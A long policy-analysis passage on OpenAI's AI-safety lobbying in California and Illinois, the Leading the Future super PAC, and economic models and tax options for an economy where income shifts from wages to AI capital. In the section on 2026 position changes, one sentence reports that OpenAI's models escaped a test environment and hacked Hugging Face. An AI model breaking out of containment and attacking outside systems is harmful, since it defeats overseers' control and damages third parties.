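Critics usually begin with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. As Salvaggio describes it, the bill included outside audits, incident reporting, safety protocols before release, protection for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The April paper has a fairly close counterpart to each of these except the whistleblower protections. The bill would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, and the paper has no close counterpart to that either.

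On 21 August OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, to oppose the bill. The company said that it supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but that the federal government should regulate them, because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and federal agencies have the relevant expertise. It argued that state regulators would compete for the same few experts, and warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. It endorsed a federal bill to give the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, the backing of Congress.

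Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, as OpenAI objected in its letter to giving enforcement to the state's attorney general and a new state board, but not to what developers would have to do. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers also criticised the company's opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

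Salvaggio allows a sympathetic reading, that OpenAI objected to regulation by a state or to the details of the bill. The letter supports the first reading. But Congress had passed no comparable law, so opposing the state bill meant going without binding rules for the time being.

The next California bill, SB 53, mainly required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. On 11 August 2025, while legislators were still negotiating the bill, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company that had agreed to let CAISI test its models might then have avoided California's reporting rules, even if the agreement did not cover reporting to the state.

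OpenAI said this would avoid duplication, and that California could not match the testing expertise of national bodies. Calvin thought the proposal might exempt OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements. The European code was also a questionable substitute. Nemitz cites an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that OpenAI and four other technology companies had helped to weaken the code.

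That month, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. Goldman (2025) reported that OpenAI had issued it as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private communications about SB 53, and he accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial rivals. Encode says that Musk does not fund it.

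Kwon's explanation would justify questions about money. It would less clearly justify a demand for messages about a state safety bill, if Calvin described the demand accurately. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Sludge (2026) reported that Brockman and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. The fund told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it supports candidates who will pass a national framework for AI, and its stated aim is to avoid different rules in every state.

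Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law that OpenAI now supports. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that when Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, while rival groups, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million in his favour. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who promised to pursue the same AI regulation. The spending probably did not decide the result, since Lasher was already the favourite and Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him.

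OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, says the company has given nothing to any super PAC, does not direct Leading the Future and cannot see into its operations. It describes the Brockmans' support as personal. Lehane has said he was consulted when the super PAC was starting but is no longer involved.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* challenges part of that account. Nathan Leamer, who runs the fund's advocacy arm, Build American AI, told the publication's reporters in text messages that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had paid for any of it. Leamer may have meant Brockman when he named OpenAI, though OpenAI says the Brockmans have not donated to Build American AI either.

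There is solid evidence that OpenAI's president paid for a campaign against a leading AI safety legislator, but only weak evidence that OpenAI itself funded or controlled it. Nobody disputes that the company's policy chief gave the campaign advice at the start.

### How OpenAI changed position in 2026

OpenAI's behaviour in the days after the April paper fitted Leicht's suspicions well. On 10 April, Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that the company supported Illinois's SB 3444. Under this bill, a developer could avoid liability for catastrophic harm, including harm caused by carelessness, if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

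By mid-May OpenAI had disowned that provision. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, in testimony quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), that the company had supported the bill as a step towards harmonised national standards. She said it had been "silent" on the liability shield, which some people took for an endorsement. This is a weak defence, since the shield was one of the most consequential parts of the bill. But OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill that AI safety organisations supported, before it passed.

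According to Transformer, OpenAI employees had pushed for a change, raising concerns about some of the company's policy actions and pressing Lehane about Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May. Leading the Future then made a similar change, endorsing the RAISE Act after spending millions against the bill's sponsor.

OpenAI changed its position again after a security failure in July, when its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier, by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the cost could create a "moat" around established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California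 after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies could not.

As it stands, the law would give OpenAI a fairly small advantage over competitors, because it applies to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Small start-ups would face compliance costs only if legislators extended the rules to them. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

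On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, which Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) described as a major push for binding requirements. The same day, Lehane endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 on independent assessors and AB 1405 on auditors. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support came too late to help them through it. It could still matter to Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 at the same stage.

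Lehane attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. He still prefers national rules, but now argues that states can start by passing similar laws for Congress to adopt later, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI has consistently wanted federal regulation, but it has almost completely reversed its earlier advice that states wait for Congress.

### Motive and merit

OpenAI's record supports the charge of inconsistency for 2024, 2025 and the first weeks after the paper, but much less so since mid-May. OpenAI has asked for stricter monitoring of its own training runs, which a company using distant economic reforms to avoid safety rules would be unlikely to do. Leicht's complaint about the economic proposals has held up better, because OpenAI has campaigned for safety bills but not for a particular tax or wealth fund bill.

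None of this shows why OpenAI changed. The new capabilities, the Hugging Face attack, pressure from staff and the spread of state laws all came within a few months, and any of them could have been enough. Critics can also attribute too much to self-interest. If they treat opposing a safety law as an attempt to escape regulation and supporting one as an attempt to burden rivals, nothing the company does could count in its favour. A better test would be whether OpenAI keeps supporting a specific federal bill when doing so hurts its business.

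Nemitz argues that nobody can evaluate the paper separately from OpenAI's lobbying. He is right about the proposals that depend on the company's good faith. OpenAI wants developers to report their own near misses, for example, and to help decide how to finance the wealth fund. A dispute over SB 53 shows the difficulty of relying on that good faith. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards promised in its own safety plan. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy and that this model lacked that ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. An independent assessor would be useful in such a case, even if the company was sincere.

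OpenAI's lobbying record is much less relevant to proposals that governments would run themselves. Whether wage insurance helps a dismissed clerk depends on how much it pays, how long it lasts, and what jobs are available nearby, none of which depend on OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047.

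## Would the gains from AI spread without new policy?

Most of the economic proposals assume that AI could make a country much richer while leaving most of its people with little of the new income. Several economists have worked out the conditions under which this would happen. They broadly agree that it depends on whether AI continues to require human labour, but disagree about how far and how quickly labour's share of income would fall.

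### A model with people, AI and machines

In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, production needs both physical capital and thinking, which they call cognitive work, and neither is much use without the other. For example, a delivery van needs a driver or a driving program, but a second driving program adds nothing without a second van.

Cognitive work, S, comes from people, H, and from AI:

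S = (βH^ω + (1−β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

The weight β reflects how much human work counts at the start, and ω captures how easily AI can replace people. If ω is negative, people and AI are complements, and extra AI is of little use without people to direct it. If ω is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes, and AI could do all the cognitive work alone. As long as pay roughly follows contribution, people's share of the income from cognitive work is:

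βH^ω / (βH^ω + (1−β)AI^ω)

Suppose β is 0.8 and H and AI both start at 1, so people's share is 80 per cent. AI then grows to 100 while human work stays the same. If ω is −1, the AI term in the formula shrinks from 0.2 to 0.002, and people's share rises to about 99.8 per cent. If ω is 0.5, the AI term grows to 2, and people's share falls to about 29 per cent.

The rise to 99.8 per cent happens because AI has become a hundred times more plentiful. An architecture firm with three architects, for example, would pay very little for its hundredth drafting program. It is short of architects, so they can charge more.

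Growiec and colleagues use the model to compare three scenarios. If AI remains a tool, its share of income rises for a while and then falls, and inequality returns towards its earlier level. Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone but others still require people. A hospital might use AI to read every scan and write every letter but still need surgeons. Workers move into the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid. Output grows much more than with AI as a tool, and the period of higher inequality may last longer, but people's share of income still eventually stabilises. People's share falls towards zero only under full automation.

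### Why the owners of computers and robots would gain

AI software costs almost nothing to copy, so an economy can have as much of it as its hardware will run. But computers and robots take time, energy and materials to build, so Growiec and colleagues expect their owners to gain most from full automation.

The table extends the worked example to the whole economy. It gives physical capital a weight of 0.3 and assumes that capital and cognitive work complement each other as strongly as people and AI do when ω is −1. These numbers are illustrative, since Growiec and colleagues do not assign numbers to their model.

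| Case | Total output | People's share | AI software's share | Physical capital's share | Pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 56% | 14% | 30% | 100 |
| AI grows 100-fold as a complement | 116 | 65% | 0.2% | 35% | 135 |
| AI grows 100-fold as a substitute, with no new machines | 257 | 7% | 16% | 77% | 30 |
| AI grows 100-fold as a substitute, with 7.8 times as many machines | 784 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 280 |

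When AI replaces people and nobody builds more machines, output more than doubles but pay falls by 70 per cent. If investors build enough machines to keep up, pay nearly triples, but labour's share of income still falls from 56 to 20 per cent. Pay therefore depends heavily on investment, while labour's share falls in both cases.

The prediction that hardware owners will take almost all the income depends on software staying much more abundant than the machines that run it, as the last row also shows. If hardware kept pace, more of the income would go to the companies that own AI models. Workers would hardly benefit from this shift because, according to Growiec and colleagues, ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. Training a leading model is so expensive that only a handful of companies do it.

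Many of those companies would also be foreign, so a country that rented its AI from them would send part of the income abroad. Measured inequality at home might then fall, because fewer rich residents would receive AI profits, but the country as a whole would be poorer.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh simulated how wages might change. Growth reached about ten times its business-as-usual rate, especially in the more aggressive scenario, but wages collapsed as the economy approached full automation. In some cases wages later recovered, once investors had accumulated enough capital to make labour scarce again.

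They also found that computing power may earn exceptional returns only while chips are scarce. Once companies have built enough chips, they could earn no more than other capital. That adjustment might take a long time, though, and chip owners could become very rich in the meantime.

Limited supplies of minerals or land, which some people expect to slow AI, would not necessarily protect workers. When Korinek and Suh added fixed resources to their model, these could slow growth until the economy stagnated, and wages collapsed as well. Governments would then have no rapidly growing economy to tax.

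### A ceiling on wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the labour share with a different model. Restrepo is a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and "supplementary" if it can. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it too. If a fixed number of farmers had to grow all the food, for example, the food supply would soon limit growth in an economy with rapidly expanding computing power.

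People could still have jobs, but the cost of computing would limit their pay. If an AI system could do a bookkeeper's annual work with $30,000 of computing power, an employer would have no reason to pay the bookkeeper more than that. The same limit would apply to supplementary work such as hotel reception. Once a receptionist's wages rose above the cost of replacing her with AI, the hotel would replace her. Output would keep growing with computing power while wages levelled off, so labour's share of income would approach zero.

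How soon this matters depends on how computing power compares with human brainpower. Restrepo cites estimates that one brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, which would put eight billion people at roughly 10^26 to 10^28. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to his paper, puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22. On these figures, capacity would have to double 13 to 20 times to match humanity's combined brainpower.

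That would take six and a half to ten years with a doubling every six months, the pace Growiec and colleagues report for the computing power used by leading AI models. With a doubling every two years, it would take 26 to 40 years. The comparison is crude, because an AI system might need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job. But it shows that the labour share could stay high for years even if Restrepo is right about where it ends up.

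Restrepo is more optimistic about total wages. He argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI, and produced more there the old way than they had contributed in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But in a competitive economy that already uses everyone efficiently, no such move could raise output. Workers must therefore contribute, and earn, at least as much in the AI economy as they would produce in the zone.

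This reassurance applies only to the total across occupations, so one occupation could lose badly while another gained. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that workers in the zone would need land and energy too, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, raise a problem that is probably more serious. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, but computers and machines already make today's workers more productive. Moving from partial to full automation could therefore leave them worse off. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. Extreme wealth might also give AI owners enough political power to stop paying workers what they contribute.

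Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018. Better algorithms can make up for some of this slowdown. They cite an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used to train language models, but warn that algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits too.

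Physical work may be much harder to automate than office work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as walking across a cluttered room, can require far more computation than mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds this difference to Restrepo's equations and finds that people could keep essential physical jobs, and a positive share of income, for a long time. They would keep them indefinitely only if machines could never do the work or computing power stopped growing. For most people alive today, keeping these jobs for several decades would be almost as good as keeping them permanently, provided that they could do them. Some people may not be able to switch to physical work, such as a translator in her fifties who would have to retrain as a roofer.

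Restrepo also shows that how wages adjust depends on what holds automation back. If the limit is computing power, wages adjust gradually as more of it becomes available, but if computing power is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, wages change in jumps. Workers with the last skill AI lacks might earn a large premium, then lose it with very little warning as soon as somebody releases a model that has the skill.

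### Who owns the capital?

A falling labour share would matter much less if everyone owned a similar amount of capital. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that ownership would become steadily more concentrated. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns on their savings.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When capital needs workers, each addition is less useful than the last, just as a third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. As capital accumulates, owners' returns fall and wages rise, which limits inequality. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this view, at least for the United States, where machines have not been easy substitutes for labour. But robots that could work without people would stay useful however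 many there were, so this limit on inequality would disappear.

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. Housing makes up about half of the wealth held by the poorer half of the country. A modest house in Kansas City would probably gain little value from automation, because it isn't useful for running a data centre. Many of the most valuable AI companies have also been private, so ordinary savers have had difficulty investing in them. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

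They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If rich people continued to save more and earn higher returns, inequality would keep rising. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machinery for underused workers to operate.

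Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that Trammell and Patel jump from a rising capital share to one of 100 per cent. He finds it plausible that AI will push the share up, perhaps from 30 to 70 per cent, but the rise could stop there. For labour's share to fall to zero, AI would have to be a perfect substitute for people in every task, or capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever.

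Capital grows only while investors expect a good enough return. Albrecht suggests that savers want perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year after depreciation. Suppose an investor buys a robot for $100,000 and wants a 5 per cent return. The robot has to earn $15,000 that year if it loses 10 per cent of its value, or $45,000 if a better model comes out and it loses 40 per cent. The rapid progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's AI obsolete, which could stop investors from accumulating capital without limit. Scarce land could have the same effect.

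The gains from AI could fail to spread long before labour's share of income reached zero. If output doubled while the labour share halved, for example, total wages would stay the same. But Albrecht is right that a labour share of zero is an extreme case, and that a policy designed for it could do damage if wages still matter. He worries in particular that taxing capital would reduce investment and hurt workers.

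### Why the gains might spread anyway

The simplest reason to doubt these predictions is that AI may not change the economy very much. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that its effects have so far been disappointing outside a few uses such as coding and telemarketing. They cite Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years.

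Acemoglu essentially estimates the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it can profitably take over by the average saving on each. If AI took over 5 per cent of the economy's work and made it 14 per cent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.7 per cent. If it took over half of all work and made it 50 per cent cheaper, the gain would be 25 per cent. His forecast therefore assumes fairly limited AI, and is of little use for predicting what would happen if the limits disappeared.

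Restrepo notes that automation can also lower wages when the productivity gain is small. If a company replaces its call-centre staff with software that is only slightly cheaper, the staff lose their jobs, but the saving is too small to create much demand for other work.

Adoption may also be slow. Companies have to reorganise their work before a new technology raises productivity, which often dips first. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper in some cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Slow adoption would give workers and governments more time, but it would not by itself change who eventually received the income.

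The most attractive argument for wider gains is that AI could become very cheap. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, points out that a model is expensive to develop but costs little to provide to each additional user. If a small exporter's annual translation bill falls from $2,000 to $50, it can keep the $1,950 or pass some of it on to customers. The labour share of income would not reflect this gain, because it doesn't measure how much people's money can buy.

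Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects AI to follow the same pattern as personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. A few companies dominated production of each, while use spread widely and open-source software gave people an alternative. Makrehchi and Zeytoon-Nejad rely on general reasoning and historical comparison, so their essays do not show how large the benefits to users will be.

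Growiec and colleagues' model, in which the share of income going to AI software eventually falls towards zero, partly supports this argument. If several companies sold AI models of similar quality, any one that charged much more than its costs would lose customers. But they would all need chips and data centres, so the owners of scarce hardware could keep most of the profit even if competition made the software cheap. That profit would shrink only when companies had built enough hardware, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

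Today's low AI prices are also a poor guide to future prices. Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI companies may be charging little in order to grow quickly, and could raise prices later. Cheap AI would help people who had lost their wages only to the extent that it lowered the cost of things they needed. They could use free legal advice, for example, but would still need money for rent.

### Jobs and output in 2026

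The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment is among young workers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford updated "Canaries", their study of American payroll records. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

The 19 per cent figure is a gap between groups, so it does not mean that AI eliminated 19 per cent of these jobs. For example, if employment of young people in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, a 19 per cent gap would put the exposed group at about 89. Part of the gap would then come from growth in the less exposed jobs. Companies could also produce the gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

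Remote work, as well as AI, may be reducing young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI. These are mainly desk jobs, and many can be done from home. Managers who find it hard to train beginners remotely might prefer experienced applicants. Researchers can test this by looking at exposed jobs that require people to come to work. If young people's employment has fallen in those jobs too, remote work cannot be the full explanation.

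Productivity studies have to distinguish activity from output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but increased releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Besides writing the code, somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. This is consistent with Growiec and colleagues' model of partial automation, in which the tasks AI cannot do limit the benefit from the ones it can.

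These findings are reasonably good evidence that AI has not yet made most workers dispensable, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence. In the model, people can keep a stable share of income under partial automation and lose it only after AI takes over the last essential tasks, so steady employment in 2026 does not rule out a later collapse in that share. The gap among young workers does not show that a collapse is coming, because AI used as a tool could also change which jobs beginners get. A more informative sign would be pay falling towards the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, in occupations where AI can do every task without help.

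## How can governments raise revenue if income shifts from wages to capital?

If pay falls towards the cost of computing, public finances will suffer early, because governments collect most of their money from people who work. US federal revenue was 17.2 per cent of GDP in 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). Individual income taxes supplied 8.7 percentage points of that, payroll taxes (which employers and workers pay on wages) 5.8, and corporate income tax only 1.5.

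*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), a RAND working paper, says that 84 per cent of federal revenue comes from labour. That is probably too high, because it almost exactly matches the combined share of payroll and individual income taxes, and people also pay individual income tax on dividends, interest and profits from selling shares. Even if a quarter of individual income tax came from capital, wages would still supply a little over 70 per cent of revenue.

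Social Security depends on wages even more. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) puts the programme's income in 2025 at $1.449 trillion, and about $1.32 trillion came from payroll taxes, according to The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026). The programme already has a shortfall unrelated to AI. It spent $160 billion more than it received in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* reports that the trustees expect its combined retirement and disability reserves to run out in 2034, when tax income would cover about 83 per cent of scheduled benefits.

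### What a shift from wages to profits would cost

Suppose 5 per cent of GDP, about $1.5 trillion, moved from wages to company profits while total output stayed the same. The Congressional Budget Office puts wages and salaries at 42.3 per cent of GDP and domestic corporate profits at 11.3 per cent. Dividing each tax by its base gives an average payroll tax of about 13.7 per cent of wages and corporate tax of about 13.3 per cent of profits.

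The official figures do not split individual income tax between wages and capital, so the table assumes that workers pay an average of 15 per cent on wages and shareholders pay an average of 5 per cent on profits left after corporate tax. The shareholder rate is low because pension funds and charities pay little or no tax on their shares, and many other owners do not sell theirs.

| Federal tax | On $100 of wages | On $100 of profits |
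|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax | $13.70 | None |
| Corporate income tax | None | $13.30 |
| Individual income tax (assumed) | $15.00 | $4.30 |
| Total | $28.70 | $17.60 |

The government would lose about $11 for every $100 that moved from wages to capital, or roughly $170 billion a year, which is 3 per cent of federal revenue. The gain in corporate tax would almost offset the loss in payroll tax. Nearly all of the loss would come from shareholders being taxed more lightly than workers. If shareholders paid the same 15 per cent as workers, the loss would be under $40 billion, and if they paid nothing, it would be about $235 billion.

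Social Security would do much worse than the government as a whole. Its payroll tax income would fall by about 12 per cent, or $156 billion, which would nearly double its 2025 shortfall. The additional corporate tax would go into the general budget, so Congress would have to vote to transfer it to Social Security. The loss would be smaller if the lost wages were those of highly paid people, since Social Security tax applies only up to a ceiling ($176,100 in 2025).

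The example leaves out growth. If AI also made the economy about 3.3 per cent larger, federal revenue would return to its original level. In a study that appears in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimate that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) cautions against relying on such estimates, partly because Congress could change the tax rules.

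The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, is less worried and advises governments to leave the tax base alone. ITIF (2026) modelled how far labour's share of income would have to drop before tax revenue fell, and called such a drop highly unlikely because displaced workers usually find other jobs. This is a reasonable forecast for partial automation, but governments could still run short of money if revenue grows more slowly than the cost of pensions, healthcare and support for people who have lost work.

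Even if everyone shared in the growth from AI, the budget would improve mainly because public spending grew more slowly than the economy. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers a case in which AI raises annual productivity growth in most of the private sector by half a percentage point and all incomes rise in proportion. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 39 per cent of GDP than it would otherwise have been. Higher revenue accounts for only 2 points of this, and slower spending growth for about 30. Existing pensioners' benefits, for example, rise with prices, while wages rise faster. The improvement would largely disappear if voters insisted that pensioners and public services share in the growth.

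The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 made lower income tax rates permanent, and Social Security's trustees expect it to reduce the programme's income from the tax on benefits. Lawmakers including Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and John Larson have introduced bills to change the ceiling on taxable wages. According to NCPSSM, a group that campaigns for Social Security, some of these proposals would also apply the tax to certain investment income. Taxing investment income is more relevant to AI, because raising the ceiling would still leave the programme dependent on wages.

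### Profits, capital gains and wealth

The most obvious response is to tax corporate profits more. Shareholders bear most of this tax at first, though workers and customers may bear some of it later if companies invest less. Multinational companies can avoid it by booking profits in countries with low rates. They can also legally reduce it by deducting interest on their debts and writing off equipment quickly, which matters for data centre owners because they have a lot of equipment.

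The Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context* shows US corporate tax revenue falling from 3.5 per cent of GDP in 1962 to an estimated 1.2 per cent in 2026. Between October 2025 and May 2026, corporate tax receipts were $210 billion, down 30 per cent from $298 billion a year earlier, while payroll tax receipts rose by 5 per cent (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). The 2025 act's generous write-offs for equipment probably explain part of that drop. Replacing wage taxes with corporate tax would therefore first require reversing a decades-long decline.

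Capital gains tax applies when someone sells an asset for more than it cost. The seller usually bears the tax, and can avoid it by not selling. A founder with $10 billion of shares can borrow $100 million against them and owe no income tax on the loan. If she keeps the shares until she dies, US law resets their taxable cost to their current value, and nobody pays capital gains tax on the increase during her lifetime. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that existing taxes already reach AI wealth, since investors will owe capital gains tax if they sell. No special AI tax is needed to reach these gains, but the current rules miss gains on shares that are never sold. Congress could close much of this gap by treating death as a sale, or by taxing gains on listed shares every year.

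An annual wealth tax would raise revenue even when owners don't sell their assets. Its main practical problem is valuation, because private AI companies are hard to value between funding rounds. Rich people can also move abroad to avoid the tax. A less obvious weakness is that it takes a smaller share of income from people who earn higher returns. A 2 per cent wealth tax takes 40 per cent of the income of someone who earns a 5 per cent return, but only 10 per cent of the income of someone who earns 20 per cent.

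That is the reverse of what Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would tax economic rent heavily but generally spare the normal return to capital, the minimum that persuades somebody to make an investment, because taxing that return discourages saving and building. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no input into the paper.)

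In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a single, unexpected levy on existing wealth would be more efficient than an annual tax on capital income, because people cannot undo investments they have already made. But a government that imposed such a levy once would struggle to convince investors that it would never do so again, and they would behave as if it might. They therefore set the levy aside as impractical. A company could also pay tax in shares instead of cash, which is one way to finance a public wealth fund.

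Several tax specialists think governments should improve these general taxes and not single out AI. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that narrow AI taxes would raise too little and favors taxing capital income more effectively. The Tax Foundation, which has since received a grant from OpenAI, wants reforms that would make sense however AI develops. The two groups would probably disagree about how heavily to tax capital. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) is more open to AI-specific measures. In August, ITEP (2026) offered Congress options ranging from stronger taxes on large corporations and wealthy investors to taxes on particular costs that AI imposes.

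### Would taxing AI returns deter innovation?

Companies develop AI because they hope to make a lot of money, so taxing the ones that succeed could lead to fewer useful inventions. The effect depends on whether their profits are rents or rewards for risk, and the two can look identical in a company's accounts.

Suppose ten AI start-ups each raise $100 million. Nine fail completely, and the tenth is eventually worth $1.2 billion. Investors put in $1 billion and got $1.2 billion back, a return of 20 per cent, which may be no more than they needed to accept the risk. The tenth company's $1.1 billion profit looks like a windfall only if the nine failures are ignored. A 50 per cent tax on that profit would take $550 million and leave the investors with an overall loss of $350 million, so they would not invest next time.

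The tax would do much less damage if the government also shared the losses. Under a cash-flow tax, companies deduct all their investment immediately, cannot deduct interest, and receive a refund if they lose money. At a 50 per cent rate, the government would in effect contribute half of the $1 billion and collect half of the $1.2 billion. The investors would earn 20 per cent on their own $500 million, the same rate as with no tax.

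Real tax systems rarely treat profits and losses symmetrically. Most let companies carry losses forward and deduct them from later profits, which doesn't help a start-up that has closed. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that symmetrical treatment is difficult to implement. Voters might object to paying failed AI companies, and some founders would set up companies intended to fail so that they could collect the payments.

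Lasting rents are safer to tax. If a company earns exceptional profits for years because it controls scarce land, radio spectrum or data that nobody can copy, a tax on the excess gives it no reason to stop. The same applies to monopoly profits that continue long after investors have recovered their costs and been rewarded for the risk. But governments can easily misjudge whether a supply is really fixed. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of rare earth deposits, whose known supply is fixed today but could grow if somebody paid for exploration.

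The objection that taxes discourage innovation is therefore strong against a steep tax on successful companies that gives no relief for failures, especially if a government introduces it after the companies succeed, but much weaker against a tax that is announced in advance and allows for losses. The Tax Policy Center agrees that taxing a true windfall would not reduce investment, but warns that such windfalls are hard to capture under the present system and that any substantial revenue may be years away.

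### Consumption, land and energy

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as wages decline, for as long as people remain the main consumers. Their model shows how quickly wage taxes would run out. If α is capital's share of output and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when tax takes more of their pay, the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of output, is:

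(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5 and labour earns 60 per cent of income, a tax on labour income can raise at most 46 per cent of output. If labour's share falls to 20 per cent, the maximum falls to 18 per cent, and collecting that much would require a tax rate of 91 per cent. American governments at all levels now raise about 25 per cent of GDP.

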